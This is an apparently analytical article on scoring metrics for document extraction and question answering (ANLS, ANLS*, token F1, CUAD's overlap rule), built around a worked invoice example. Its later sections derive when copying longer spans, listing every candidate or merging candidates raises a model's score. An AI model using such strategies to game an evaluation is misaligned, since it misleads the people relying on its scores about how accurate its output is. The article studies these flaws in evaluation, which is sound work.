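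Swapping two keys lowers the score much less when their values look alike. Suppose the invoice also had a due date, 2026-04-11, and the model swapped it with the invoice date. The two dates have a similarity of 0.8, so the record would score 14.6/15, or 0.97. An accounting system that used this record would show the invoice as due a month before the invoice date.

An exception in ANLS* can give an incomplete answer full credit. For a gold list of "Hello" and "World", a list containing only "Hello" scores 0.5, but the bare string "Hello" scores 1. Peer and colleagues included this exception because older question-answering datasets store alternative answers as a list, and any one of them is correct. However, the exception also applies to lists that require every item. If an invoice covered three purchase orders and the gold value listed all three numbers, a model could get full credit by returning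 one of them as a bare string.

### A wrong total in a good record

Suppose a record has eleven fields, and a model extracts ten correctly but reads the total as "9,284.50" instead of "1,284.50". One of the total's eight characters is wrong, so the total scores 0.88 and the record averages 0.99. Even if the total scored 0, the record would average 0.91.

ANLS* gives each individual value the same weight, however deeply it is nested. An invoice with 100 line items of three values each, plus five other fields, has 305 values, and the invoice total is just one of them. Long tables therefore reduce the influence of the fields that a payment depends on. In the 369-field record from *ExtractBench*, one field that scores 0 lowers the average by less than 0.003.

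This can put a worse system ahead of a better one. Take 100 invoices like Harbor Paper's, each with 14 values. One system gets the first digit of every total wrong, as above, and everything else right, so it averages 0.991. Another extracts 99 invoices perfectly and returns nothing for the last one, so it averages 0.990. With the first system, the payer would overpay every invoice by 8,000, while the second would leave a clerk with one invoice to enter by hand.

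Many records can also contain errors even when the average over fields is high. If a model reads each of the 14 values correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, only about 65% of its records have no errors. Real errors tend to cluster on bad scans, which would raise that share. Developers can measure the share directly by counting the records with no errors.

The ANLS* package can report a separate score for each key, which helps to find weak fields, but these scores still include partial credit. In an example on its PyPI page, a record about a pet has six values, and three of them are wrong: an age of 31 instead of 3, an amount of 12.1 instead of 12.3, and an identifier of 3 instead of 2. The record scores 0.71. The key for amounts scores 0.88, although one of its two amounts is wrong.

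DUDE has a similar problem when it tests whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, because it counts any answer that scores above 0.5 as correct. A list with two of its three items scores 0.67, so it counts as correct, just like a complete list.

### What the ANLS* authors claim and tested

Under the published formulas, ANLS* gives the same score as ANLS for most single strings but not in every case, although Peer and his co-authors describe it as a "drop-in-replacement" that leaves existing ANLS scores unchanged. ANLS* keeps a similarity of exactly 0.5, which the formula from Biten and colleagues sets to zero. It also applies the cut-off inside lists, so the answer "2020, 1996" about Anna M. Rivers scores 0.5 under ANLS* and 0.63 under the formula from Tito and colleagues.

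The ANLS* paper also says that the metric is suitable for evaluating generative models and should be widely adopted. Its evidence is 18 small worked examples and a benchmark of more than 20 language models with three methods of presenting a document to a model. The benchmark covers two question-answering datasets and five extraction datasets, including receipts, nondisclosure agreements and charity reports. The paper's own method, which it calls SFT and does not describe, scored highest on five of the seven datasets.

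The benchmark shows that ANLS* works with many kinds of output. Peer's team did not compare the scores with human judgments or with the effort needed to correct the output, so the benchmark does not test whether a higher score means a more accurate or more useful record. The team also used few samples, 100 for each single-page dataset and 20 for each multi-page one, according to the package's PyPI page. With 20 samples, one answer can change the average by up to 0.05, which is more than the gap between GPT-4.5 (0.777) and Claude 3.7 (0.790) on the multi-page version of DocVQA.

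## How much credit does a wrong value get?

Under edit similarity and ANLS, a wrong total still earns most of the points for its field. The score depends on how many characters are wrong and how long the value is, regardless of how the errors change its meaning.

### Every wrong character costs the same

If an answer replaces k of the n characters in a gold value, its similarity is 1 − k/n, because it still has n characters and takes at most k edits to correct. The similarity is slightly higher if shifting part of the string saves an edit. Leaving out k characters also lowers the similarity by k/n. Adding k characters lowers it a little less, by k/(n + k), because edit similarity divides by the length of the longer string, which is now the answer. ANLS keeps the similarity as the score only if it is above one half.

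| Gold value | Answer | Effect of the difference | Edits | ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,284.50 | 1284.50 | none | 1 | 0.875 |
| 1,284.50 | 1,284.51 | 0.01 too high | 1 | 0.875 |
| 1,284.50 | 7,284.50 | 6,000 too high | 1 | 0.875 |
| 1,284.50 | 11,284.50 | 10,000 too high | 1 | 0.89 |
| INV-20417 | INV-20471 | a different invoice | 2 | 0.78 |
| 2026-03-12 | 2026-12-03 | almost nine months late | 4 | 0.60 |
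| 2026-03-12 | 12 March 2026 | none | 11 | 0 |

If the correct total is "1,284.50", leaving out the comma scores 0.875, and so does "7,284.50", which is 6,000 too high. "11,284.50" is 10,000 too high but scores slightly more, because the extra digit makes the string longer. A policy trained on this score would get seven eighths of the full reward for answering "7,284.50".

The invoice number loses two ninths of the credit for one pair of swapped neighboring characters, because edit distance has no operation for a swap and counts two substitutions. A program that confuses the month and the day produces "2026-12-03" instead of "2026-03-12". Four of the ten characters are wrong, but the date still scores 0.6, while the correct date written in words scores 0.

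An error lowers the score less when the value is longer. One wrong digit lowers the score of a three-digit quantity by a third, but that of a 22-character German bank account number (IBAN) by only 1/22. The wrong account number scores 0.95, although a bank would reject it.

Fixed formatting gives wrong values further credit. Every date in 2026, written as on the Harbor Paper invoice, starts with "2026-" and has a second hyphen in the same place. These six of the ten characters always match, so any date in the right year scores at least 0.6, even if the system ignores the page and returns 1 January every time. All invoice numbers from INV-20000 to INV-20999 share their first six characters, so each scores at least 0.67 against any other.

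Amounts vary more. Two random totals between 1,000.00 and 9,999.99 can be counted on to share only the comma and the decimal point, and a random guess passes the cut-off only about 2% of the time. Round amounts score higher. "1,200.00" and "3,450.00" share the comma, the decimal point and three zeros, for a score of 0.63, and any two four-figure multiples of ten score at least that much. Such numbers are common in price lists, deposits and contract sums.

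Token F1 follows the same rule with words instead of characters. If j of the m words in a value are wrong and the length stays the same, the score is 1 − j/m. An amount on its own is a single word, so a wrong digit normally reduces the score to 0. If the gold value also includes a label or a unit, a wrong amount gets partial credit. "Total due 7,284.50" scores 0.67 against "total due 1,284.50" because two of the three words match.

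### What the 0.5 cut-off can and cannot separate

Biten and colleagues argue only briefly that the cut-off separates misread text from wrongly chosen text. They reason that if the normalized distance exceeds 0.5, the system got half of the answer wrong and must have returned "the wrong text selected from the options".

This is only a reason to think that very different strings come from the wrong text. Partial credit also relies on the assumption that fairly similar strings come from the right text, and Biten's team offers no argument for that. The assumption was reasonable for most of their photographs, but not for prices. In one of their examples, the question is what bananas cost per kilo, and the answer is "$11.98". If the next price tag read "$12.98", choosing it by mistake would score 0.83.

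Both parts of the assumption are false for business documents. The table shows one answer of each kind for the Harbor Paper invoice, supposing the page also mentions an earlier invoice, INV-20388.

| | Spelled like the gold value | Spelled differently |
|---|---|---|
| **Right text** | "Harb0r Paper Supply" as the vendor: 0.95 | "12 March 2026" as the date: 0 |
| **Wrong text** | "INV-20388" as the invoice number: 0.67 | "net 30 days" as the vendor: 0 |

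The cut-off works as intended for the two vendor answers, but it gives credit to the wrong invoice number and none to the correct date. This happens because it separates similar strings from dissimilar ones, and on this page similarity is a poor guide to which text the system chose.

A one-digit error is the hardest to score. Suppose the correct total is "1,284.50" and a system returns "7,284.50". It may have misread a faint 1 as a 7, or it may have copied a different amount, such as an account balance, from elsewhere on the page. Both errors produce the same pair of strings, so a formula that compares only those strings must give them the same score, whatever its cut-off or divisor.

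Even a genuine misreading deserves less leniency than it did in 2019, when OCR was often a separate program. *DocIntent* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes later systems as dropping the OCR module and reading the image directly, so a wrong digit can no longer be attributed to a different program. In either case, the supplier receives the wrong amount.

A higher cut-off would remove some of the credit, but any cut-off below 1 would still give credit to a wrong value if it is long enough and has only one wrong digit. With one wrong character, a value of n characters has a similarity of 1 − 1/n, which reaches a cut-off t once n is at least 1/(1 − t). At 0.8, values of five characters or more can contain one wrong character and still score. At 0.9, the minimum is ten characters, so the wrong total would score 0, but a ten-character date with one wrong digit would still get 0.9 if the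 metric keeps scores equal to the cut-off. The higher cut-off would also remove credit for small errors in short names, such as "gemors" for "GemOro" in Biten's photographs.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues point out that Biten's team did not justify the 0.5 threshold with a validation study and that most later work copied it. Huang and colleagues still use 0.5 in 2026, citing earlier practice. In a small test, Nourbakhsh and colleagues paired each of 100 answers to DocVQA questions with the most similar passage in its document. Three annotators marked whether the answer referred to that passage, allowing for slight changes in spelling. A similarity of 0.3 separated matches from mismatches best, identifying mismatches with an F1 of 0.94 (calculated on the match-or-mismatch labels, not on words).

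This does not mean that ANLS should use 0.3. To locate answers on the page, Nourbakhsh's team needed annotators to judge whether two strings named the same stretch of text, not whether the answer was correct. The answer "INV-20388" perfectly matches the earlier invoice number on the page but is still wrong. Lowering the ANLS cut-off to 0.3 would give credit to more wrong values, such as "18.60" for "12.75", which have a similarity of 0.4. The sample was also small and consisted of answers that mix digits with other characters, so it provides little evidence about names.

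### Which answer do people prefer?

The same paper compares ANLS with human judgment. Nourbakhsh and colleagues proposed a rival score, SMuDGE, which compares numbers exactly and gives credit for finding an answer in the right area of the page. They then looked for questions where two models gave different answers and ANLS and SMuDGE ranked those answers differently. Three researchers saw the question, the gold value and both answers, and decided which answer should score higher or whether both should score the same.

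The paper prints five of these cases. The numbers in brackets are the similarity scores it reports.

| Gold value | Answer that ANLS prefers | Other answer | People preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-29 year olds | 18-24 year olds (0.93) | 18-29 group (0.53) | 18-29 group |
| thursday 22 october | saturday 24 october (0.74) | thursday (0) | thursday |
| 1,000 i.u. plus basic requirements | basic requirements (0.54) | 1,000 (0) | 1,000 |
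| august 1, 1983 | August 1983 (0.78) | The date of the letter is August 1, 1983. (0) | neither |
| 2.72 | 2. 72 (0.80) | #infographic (0) | 2. 72 |

The question in the first row asks which age group uses social media the most. "18-24 year olds" is the wrong age group, but only one of its 15 characters is wrong. "18-29 group" has the right age group but loses almost half its score for replacing "year olds" with "group". In the next two rows, people preferred an incomplete answer to one that was wrong or left out the number.

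For the letter date, the researchers wanted "August 1983", which has no day, to score the same as a sentence with the full date, so they were not simply judging correctness. Equal scores may be fair for a reader who asks roughly when someone wrote a letter, but a payment program can't use a due date without a day.

The researchers agreed well, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect). Nourbakhsh and colleagues kept the cases on which at least two of the three agreed: 28 from DocVQA, 86 from its multi-page version MP-DocVQA and 66 from InfographicVQA. The researchers sided with SMuDGE in most cases on all three benchmarks. ANLS did better on InfographicVQA, which had the most misspelled numbers, than on the other two.

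These 180 cases are good evidence of what people prefer when the two metrics disagree, but not of how often ANLS agrees with people overall, because the team excluded every pair that both metrics ranked the same way. If the metrics rank most pairs alike, people could disagree with ANLS in nearly all of these cases and still agree with it most of the time. The team sampled up to 100 cases per benchmark and notes that some benchmarks had fewer qualifying cases. With agreement this high, the 28 cases from DocVQA probably mean that disagreements were hard to find there.

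In another of the paper's examples, the gold value is "up to 12 milligrams". ANLS gives 0.95 to "up to 1z milligrams" and only 0.58 to "up to 12 mgs", which has the right quantity. Nourbakhsh and colleagues object that the higher-scoring answer gets the key number wrong. That error is easy to catch, because a reader would notice the misreading and a program that expects a number would reject it. "Up to 13 milligrams" is the more dangerous error, because it would also score 0.95 but raise no suspicion. On the invoice, "1,2B4.50" and "1,234.50" both score 0.875 as the total, but only the second would reach payment.

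### Does the near-miss credit change rankings?

Nourbakhsh's team also rescored the top ten entries on the September 2024 DocVQA leaderboard with SMuDGE. Human performance and the model Qwen2-VL kept their places, and every other entry moved by at least one. The ranking changed least for answers made up only of letters and more for answers with digits, as one would expect if ANLS were too generous with wrong numbers.

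People still ranked first on answers that contained only text or a mix of text and numbers, but fell behind two models on purely numeric answers. Nourbakhsh and colleagues attribute this to rephrasing. For example, people wrote "-16.1%" where the gold value was "(16.1%)", and "about 1,700" where it was "1,700". ANLS gives these answers 0.71 and 0, so rephrasing was already lowering people's scores.

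However, SMuDGE changes how an answer is compared with the gold value and also gives credit for the answer's position on the page. In the version used for these rankings, the comparison makes up only a quarter of the score and position makes up the rest. When the team gave the comparison more weight, the rankings moved closer to those of ANLS, so most of the reshuffling seems to come from the credit for position and less from the treatment of numbers. The rankings changed little on DocVQA and MP-DocVQA, where the old and new ones remained strongly correlated, and changed most on InfographicVQA.

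A ranking can stay the same even when every score in it is too high. If all ten systems get most of the credit for their wrong totals, they keep their order, and a company choosing among them would pick the same one under either metric. But the company would underestimate how many invoices need checking.

### Long correct answers can score zero

ANLS has the opposite problem when the gold value is a paragraph. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) tested models on 719 questions about PDFs with a median length of 34 pages. The gold answers paraphrase the source, often combining information from several places, and have a median length of 264 characters in English and 93 in Chinese. A model is therefore unlikely to produce the same string.

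The team tested six models with two prompts each, and one of the models again after further training. One prompt asked for the coordinates of the supporting passages and the other for quotations from them. Another model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, scored each answer against the gold answer from 0 to 5, which the paper converts to 0 to 100. Across the 13 combinations, the judge's average scores ranged from 37 to 92, and ANLS ranged from 0.0 to 8.7, also out of 100. The table shows four of these combinations.

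| Model | Supporting evidence given as | ANLS | Similarity without cut-off | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | coordinates | 0.0 | 6.0 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | quotations | 7.9 | 24.8 | 90.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | coordinates | 1.3 | 18.0 | 39.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | quotations | 1.9 | 18.4 | 37.2 |

The answers the judge rated highest received the lowest ANLS. Changing the prompt for Qwen3.5-27B raised ANLS by 7.9 points, although the judge rated the resulting answers slightly lower. ANLS therefore depended mostly on how the model wrote its answers.

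Removing the cut-off does not solve the problem. It raises the scores, but Qwen3.5-27B with coordinates still has the lowest of all 13. Liu and colleagues also compared similarity without the cut-off to the judge's scores question by question. The correlation was never above 0.34, and for one model it was 0.11.

Length explains part of this, and different wording explains the rest. Every extra character takes an edit, so the similarity of two strings cannot exceed the length of the shorter divided by the length of the longer. An answer more than twice as long as the gold value always scores 0, however accurate it is. Qwen3.5-27B's average similarity was 6 out of 100, so many of its answers were probably several times too long.

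A model judge can make mistakes, and Liu and colleagues did not check this one's scores against human scores. But only enormous errors could explain a gap between 92 and 0. Liu and colleagues report the judge's scores as their main result and ANLS only in an appendix.

In a contract, both problems can occur in one field. Suppose the gold value is "this agreement shall not renew automatically". An answer that drops the word "not" reverses the meaning but scores 0.91 under both ANLS and token F1. "It ends unless both parties sign an extension" is a fair summary of the clause, but it scores 0 under ANLS, and 0 under token F1 because it shares no words with the gold value.

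### How far is ANLS above exact match?

If ANLS and exact-match accuracy clean up strings in the same way, the gap between a system's two scores is the total partial credit it received. Wrong values can't account for more than this total, and they usually account for less, because it also includes credit for answers with harmless differences such as a missing comma.

Few recent papers give both numbers for DocVQA. *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports them for four models, as part of testing ways to make a model focus on the relevant part of an image. The table shows results for the unmodified models, along with the volunteers and the best BERT baseline from the original DocVQA paper. The last column gives the average ANLS of the answers that were not exact matches.

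| System | Exact match | ANLS | Gap | Average for inexact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 94.4 | 98.1 | 3.7 | 0.66 |
| BERT baseline | 55.8 | 66.5 | 10.7 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.3 | 70.0 | 15.7 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 49.7 | 66.1 | 16.4 | 0.33 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 14.0 | 24.4 | 10.4 | 0.12 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11.2 | 19.8 | 8.6 | 0.10 |

An inexact answer that gets any credit earns between half a point and a full point, so the 15.7-point gap for Qwen2.5-VL-7B means that between 16% and 31% of its answers were inexact but still received credit. Nobody has sorted these answers into wrong values and harmless variants, so wrong values could account for anywhere from a small share to most of that credit.

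The two metrics can also rank improvements differently. Ge and colleagues compared their method, CARVE, with ViCrop and SD-RPN. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ViCrop had more exact answers than SD-RPN (57.6% against 55.9%) but a lower ANLS (70.8 against 72.2). On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CARVE had slightly more exact answers than SD-RPN (12.4% against 12.2%) but a lower ANLS (28.2 against 29.2).

ViCrop raised the ANLS of LLaVA-1.5-13B from 24.4 to 31.2, but raised exact match only from 14.0% to 14.4%. Almost the entire ANLS gain came from answers that still did not match the gold value. Some of them may have been correct in another format, but a developer who saw only ANLS would assume that the model had learned to answer many more questions. By contrast, CARVE raised the exact match of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 8.7 points and its ANLS by only 6.0, as one would expect if near misses had turned into exact answers.

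These gaps are probably much larger than they would be under normal conditions. Ge and colleagues gave the Qwen models images of 448 by 448 pixels, which makes small print on a full page hard to read. *Keep Images in Sight* allowed up to 1,024 pixels on each side and reports an ANLS of 93.5 for the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 70.0 here. When images are more legible, a model misreads fewer characters and so gets credit for fewer near misses.

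Newer models score higher still. Huang and colleagues report an ANLS of 95.3 for Qwen3.5-9B and 95.6 for Gemini-3.1-Pro on the ordinary DocVQA test set. Without exact-match figures, we can only estimate how many answers are exact. If Gemini's inexact answers score 0.66 on average, like the volunteers', about 87% of its answers are exact. If they score 0.24, like the BERT baseline's, about 94% are. An ANLS of 95.6 could therefore mean one inexact answer in eight or one in seventeen, and a company that has to check the inexact answers would need more than twice as many people in the first case.

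### Where partial credit makes sense

The case for partial credit is strongest for names. If a system returns "Harb0r Paper Supply", a program can find the closest entry in the company's list of suppliers. Names use only a tiny fraction of the possible letter combinations, so changing one letter usually produces a string that is nobody's name, and the nearest real name is probably the right one. A wrong digit in an amount can't be detected or corrected this way, because it always produces another possible amount and there is no list of correct totals to compare it with.

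Despite their criticism, Nourbakhsh and colleagues defend edit distance for text. In their example, "apple" is written with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. The edit similarity between the two strings is 0.8, while a metric based on whole words or on numerical representations of meaning could treat them as very different. Their own score still uses edit similarity for answers made up entirely of letters.

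Partial credit can be right for numbers too. In the last of the five cases that people judged, the gold value was "2.72" and a model answered "2. 72". People preferred this answer to "#infographic", and ANLS also scored it higher, but SMuDGE gave both answers 0. A stray space does not change the quantity, so a metric that gives "2. 72" no credit is too strict.

Wrong names and words can still score high. "Harper Paper Supply" differs from "Harbor Paper Supply" by two letters and scores 0.89. If the buyer deals with both companies, the closest entry in its list will be the wrong one, and the score doesn't show the error. In an address, "Austria" scores 0.78 against "Australia".

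Fields with a few fixed options are worse. "Paid" scores 0.67 against "unpaid", and "approved" scores 0.67 against "not approved". A rule that is strict only about numbers would still give these errors partial credit. There is little reason to give them any, because someone who sees "paid" in the answer can't tell that it should be "unpaid", whereas they could correct a spelling mistake.

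## When does copying a longer passage raise the score?

Span copying means filling a field with a longer verbatim passage that contains, or may contain, the gold value. For the payment terms of the Harbor Paper invoice, a model can return the whole line, "payment terms net 30 days from receipt of goods", instead of extracting only "net 30 days". A payment program would still have to find that value in the line. Some metrics penalize the extra words heavily, some lightly, and some not at all.

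### The score of a copied span

Suppose the gold value has g words and the copied span has L words, counted after the clean-up, and the span contains the whole gold value. Recall is then 1 and precision is g/L, so:

token F1 = 2g / (g + L)

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, use the same ratio as a training reward to discourage overlong answers.

For edit similarity, let the gold value have m characters and the copy n. The n − m extra characters take one edit each, so:

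edit similarity = 1 − (n − m)/n = m/n

If a copied passage of n characters contains the gold value of m characters, ANLS equals m/n when n is less than 2m and 0 otherwise. A containment score gives full credit whenever the gold value appears in the answer, so it stays at 1 however long the passage is. A recall-only score also stays at 1.

| Answer for the terms field | Words | Characters | Token F1 | ANLS | Containment |
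|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| net 30 days | 3 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| terms net 30 days | 4 | 17 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 1 |
| payment terms net 30 days | 5 | 25 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| net 30 days from receipt of goods | 7 | 33 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| payment terms net 30 days from receipt of goods | 9 | 47 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

Copying the label "payment terms" along with the value reduces the ANLS score to 0, because the label is longer than the value. Token F1 falls more slowly and never reaches 0, but copying a 300-word page into the field would score only 6/303, or about 0.02.

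Under token F1 and ANLS, a model that can extract the exact value loses points by adding text to it, because g/L and m/n both fall below 1 once the copy is longer than the gold value. Under containment, the copy and the exact answer score the same, so a model could put the full text of the page into every field and score 1 on each field whose gold value appears verbatim on the page.

### When a copy beats a guess

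Copying can still pay if the short answer is likely to be wrong. Let p be the chance that the short answer is exactly right, and w the average score it gets when it is wrong. Let c be the chance that the copied passage contains the gold value, and S the score of a copy that does. If a passage without the gold value scores 0, copying pays when:

c × S > p + (1 − p) × w

The right side is the expected score of the short answer. For the terms field, the whole line certainly contains the gold value, so c is 1, and S is 0.5 under token F1. If the model's wrong answers are like "due on receipt", which shares no words with "net 30 days", then w is 0 and copying the line has the higher expected score whenever the model's confidence in its short answer is below 50%. If they are like "net 60 days", w is 0.67, so the short answer always scores higher than the copy, even when its number is certain to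 be wrong.

The condition also gives the longest copy worth making. Call the expected score of the short answer V. Under token F1, copying pays as long as:

L < g × (2c/V − 1)

With c at 1 and V at 0.5, copying a passage raises the score for lengths up to three times that of the gold value. The limit drops to one and a half times at a V of 0.8, and to about 1.1 times at 0.95. A model that struggles with a field therefore has much more to gain from copying than one that reads nearly every field correctly.

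ANLS sets a tighter limit. The copy has to be shorter than twice the gold value, and m/n has to exceed the expected score of the short answer. That score is often high because ANLS gives partial credit for near misses. For example, the near miss "net 60 days" earns 0.91, so a copy can beat it only by adding a single character to the gold value. Partial credit for wrong digits is a fault when the metric is used to compare systems, but here it removes most of the reason to copy.

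Copying also helps only when the model can roughly locate the value but can't reliably choose which part of the text to return. If it is just as unreliable at locating the value, c falls along with p, and copying loses much of its advantage. The right conditions are more likely in a paragraph that mentions a deposit, a balance and a late fee than in an invoice with a clear label next to each value.

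Under containment, S is 1, so extra length doesn't lower the score, and any increase in the chance of including the gold value raises the expected score. The best answer is therefore the longest one the system allows.

### Listing every candidate

A model can also cover several possibilities without copying one continuous passage. Suppose an invoice shows k dates, each equally likely to be the one the field asks for. SQuAD's clean-up turns each date into a single word if it is written as on the Harbor Paper invoice. Picking one date at random scores 1/k on average. A list of all k dates always contains the right one, so with g = 1 and L = k, it scores 2/(k + 1) every time.

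| Candidates (k) | Guess one | List all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Listing all k candidates gives a higher average score than guessing one whenever k is above 1, because 2k is then larger than k + 1. For large k, the average score is almost twice as high. Listing only j of the k candidates gives an average score of 2j/(k(j + 1)), which rises with every candidate added, so a partial list scores between a single guess and the full list.

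Researchers knew about this property of F1 before anyone used F1 to train language models. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, studied programs that assign labels to documents and proved that a classifier with no information about which items are positive maximizes its expected F1 by marking all of them positive. Their formula for the expected score reduces to 2/(k + 1) when exactly one of k items is positive.

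The candidates are seldom equally likely, so a model may do best with a partial list. If it lists one-word candidates from most to least probable, and the first j have a combined probability P, the expected F1 is 2P/(j + 1). Adding the next candidate raises this if its probability is more than P/(j + 1), half the current expected F1. Lipton and colleagues derive the same threshold for classifiers with accurate probabilities, which should mark an item positive if its probability is at least half the best achievable F1.

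If three candidate dates have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, naming only the first gives an expected score of 0.50, naming the first two gives 0.53, and naming all three gives 0.50. Adding the second candidate raises the expected score only if it is more than half as likely as the first, which is impossible when the first has a probability of at least two-thirds.

Exact match can favor a different answer than F1 does, even when the probabilities are the same. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers* (Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues, 2013) shows that an all-or-nothing score favors the single most likely answer, while the answer with the highest expected F1 can be different. In the example, a model that names the first date and a model that names the first two may have read the page equally well, but the second has adapted its output to F1. Lipton and colleagues call this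 behavior "far from desirable" in their case study, where a classifier chose subject terms for biomedical articles from 26,853 possibilities. When the classifier had no useful evidence about a rare term, the best strategy for one common average of F1 was to assign that term often.

Candidates that share words can be merged instead of listed. Suppose the payment terms are equally likely to be "net 30 days" or "net 60 days". Guessing one of them earns a token F1 of 1 if right and 0.67 if wrong, an average of 0.83. The merged answer "net 30 60 days" contains all three words of either value and earns 6/7, or 0.86, even though a buyer couldn't calculate a due date from it. The advantage is small and disappears with a third candidate. If "net 90 days" is equally likely too, "net 30 60 90 days" earns 0.75, while a guess averages 0.78.

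Listing two possible dates does not raise the ANLS score. "2026-03-12 2026-04-11" has 21 characters and either date has 10, so the similarity is 0.48 and the score is 0. Guessing one of the two scores 0.90 on average, because the wrong date still scores 0.8. Removing the space between the dates gives a similarity of exactly 0.5, which the formula from Biten and colleagues sets to 0. Versions of ANLS that keep a similarity of 0.5 would give half credit, still far less than guessing earns on average.

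The cut-off is an effective limit on listing candidates of any length. A list of two values separated by a space is more than twice as long as the shorter value, so it scores 0 when the shorter value is correct. When the longer value is correct, the list can score above 0.5, but the longer value alone would score 1. A model that gives only the longer value therefore does at least as well in both cases.

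### Long clauses and the overlap rule in CUAD

Copying twenty extra words along with a one-word date reduces token F1 to 2/22, or 0.09. Copying twenty extra words with a 40-word contract clause gives a 60-word paragraph, which scores 80/100, or 0.8. The score depends only on the ratio of the two lengths, and a sentence or paragraph is usually many times longer than a date but often less than twice as long as a clause. ANLS gives the 60-word paragraph about 0.67, assuming the extra words are of average length. Long text fields are therefore the only fields where an answer can include many extra words and still score well on both metrics.

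Contract review has its own scoring rule for such fields. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *CUAD*, introduced a dataset of 510 contracts in which law students and lawyers marked 13,101 clauses in 41 categories, such as governing law and renewal term. A model has to mark the start and end of each relevant passage. To decide whether a marked passage matches a gold clause, Hendrycks and his co-authors use the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in either:

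J = shared words / words in either text

A passage counts as a match if its Jaccard similarity to the gold clause, J, is at least 0.5. If the passage contains the whole clause, J = g/L, where g is the number of distinct words in the clause and L is the number in the passage. A passage with twice as many distinct words as the clause therefore scores exactly 0.5 and gets full credit.

The next table compares this rule with the other metrics. It assumes that the copy contains the gold value, that no word repeats, and that the extra words have average length.

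| Length of copy relative to gold value | Token F1 | Edit similarity | ANLS | CUAD match | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 times | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 times | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In CUAD, a copy that contains the whole clause gets full credit until it has twice as many distinct words as the clause. One more distinct word reduces the credit to zero. Token F1 and ANLS lower the score for extra words, so trimming an answer can raise it. Under CUAD's rule, trimming gains nothing within the limit, so a longer passage is the safer choice whenever there is even slight doubt about where a clause begins or ends.

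Hendrycks and colleagues briefly justify the 0.5 threshold as "qualitatively reasonable" because it requires a high overlap. This is fair for their purpose, since the model highlights passages for a lawyer to read and the gold clauses of one category take up, on average, only about 0.25% of a contract. Even if the highlighted passages are twice as long as the gold clauses, the lawyer can still skip more than 99% of the text. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that at a precision of about 30%, a lawyer reads about two irrelevant clauses for every relevant one, but two systems can have that same precision while one returns twice as much text per clause. The threshold works less well when the output goes into a database, because a program that expects one notice period may get a passage containing two different ones.

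Hugging Face's *Official evaluation script for CUAD dataset* turns both texts into sets of words, so a repeated word counts once and a long copy can score slightly higher than the formula suggests. Suppose the gold clause is "this agreement shall not renew automatically" and the copy is "this agreement shall not renew automatically and this agreement shall end on 31 December 2027". The copy has 15 words, two and a half times as many as the clause, but only 12 different ones, so J is 6/12 and the copy counts as a match. Contracts often repeat terms such as "party" and "agreement", so this will raise the scores of most long copies a little.

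One passage can also match several gold clauses. If two neighboring clauses of equal length have no words in common, a passage that covers both has a J of 0.5 with each, and the script counts both as found. The passage's token F1 with each clause would be 0.67.

For the "Parties" category only, the script also accepts any passage that contains the gold text. A contract usually names all its signatories in the opening paragraph. Returning that paragraph, or the whole contract, would match all of those names and give a precision and recall of 1, but someone would still have to pick them out.

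*Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (Tekin, 2026) shows how much such details can matter. Tekin first scored a model's output on 102 test contracts with his own program, which lacked the official script's exception for "Parties" and treated repeated spaces differently from that script. After he corrected both, recall on the same 30,331 passages rose from 77.7% to 82.0%. He does not report how much of the increase came from the exception alone.

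CUAD also lets a system return several passages for one question, and precision falls only for those that match no gold clause. If five overlapping versions of a clause all pass the threshold, the script counts one clause found and no errors. In Tekin's results with slightly adjusted settings, the model returned 30,464 passages. Of these, 6,192 matched a gold clause, but they recovered only 2,172 different clauses, almost three matching passages for each. A system unsure of a clause's boundaries can therefore return several versions, and only one has to match for the clause to count as found.

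This model did not score well overall. Its other 24,272 passages matched nothing, so its precision was 8.2%. It is an older model with settings chosen for high recall, and was not trained on this score with reinforcement learning. The duplicates came from how the program selects passages and aren't evidence of an exploit, but they show that ordinary output can already benefit from the rule.

Clauses of 40 words are common in these contracts. Tekin grouped the answerable questions by the length of their longest gold clause, with cut points at 6, 31 and 57 words. About a third fell into the longest group, where the rule allows at least 57 or so extra distinct words. Recall was lowest in that group, at 74.1%, compared with 88.0% in the shortest. The room for extra words evidently did not make long clauses easy to find, although the groups also differ in their categories and difficulty.

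### Where does the answer end?

Annotators often disagree about how much text the gold value should include, as Rajpurkar and colleagues found on SQuAD. Even a model that reads the line correctly can't determine whether the gold value is "net 30 days" or "net 30 days from receipt of goods".

Token F1 penalizes extra words slightly less than missing ones. Adding d words to a gold value of g words lowers the score by d/(2g + d), while leaving out d words lowers it by d/(2g − d), which is always more. With a five-word value, two extra words reduce the score to 0.83 and two missing words reduce it to 0.75.

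Suppose the annotator was equally likely to choose "net 30 days", "net 30 days from receipt" or "net 30 days from receipt of goods", which have three, five and seven words. The short answer scores 0.78 on average, the middle one 0.86 and the long one 0.81. A model that is unsure of the boundaries therefore does best here with the middle answer, but it loses less by including too much than too little.

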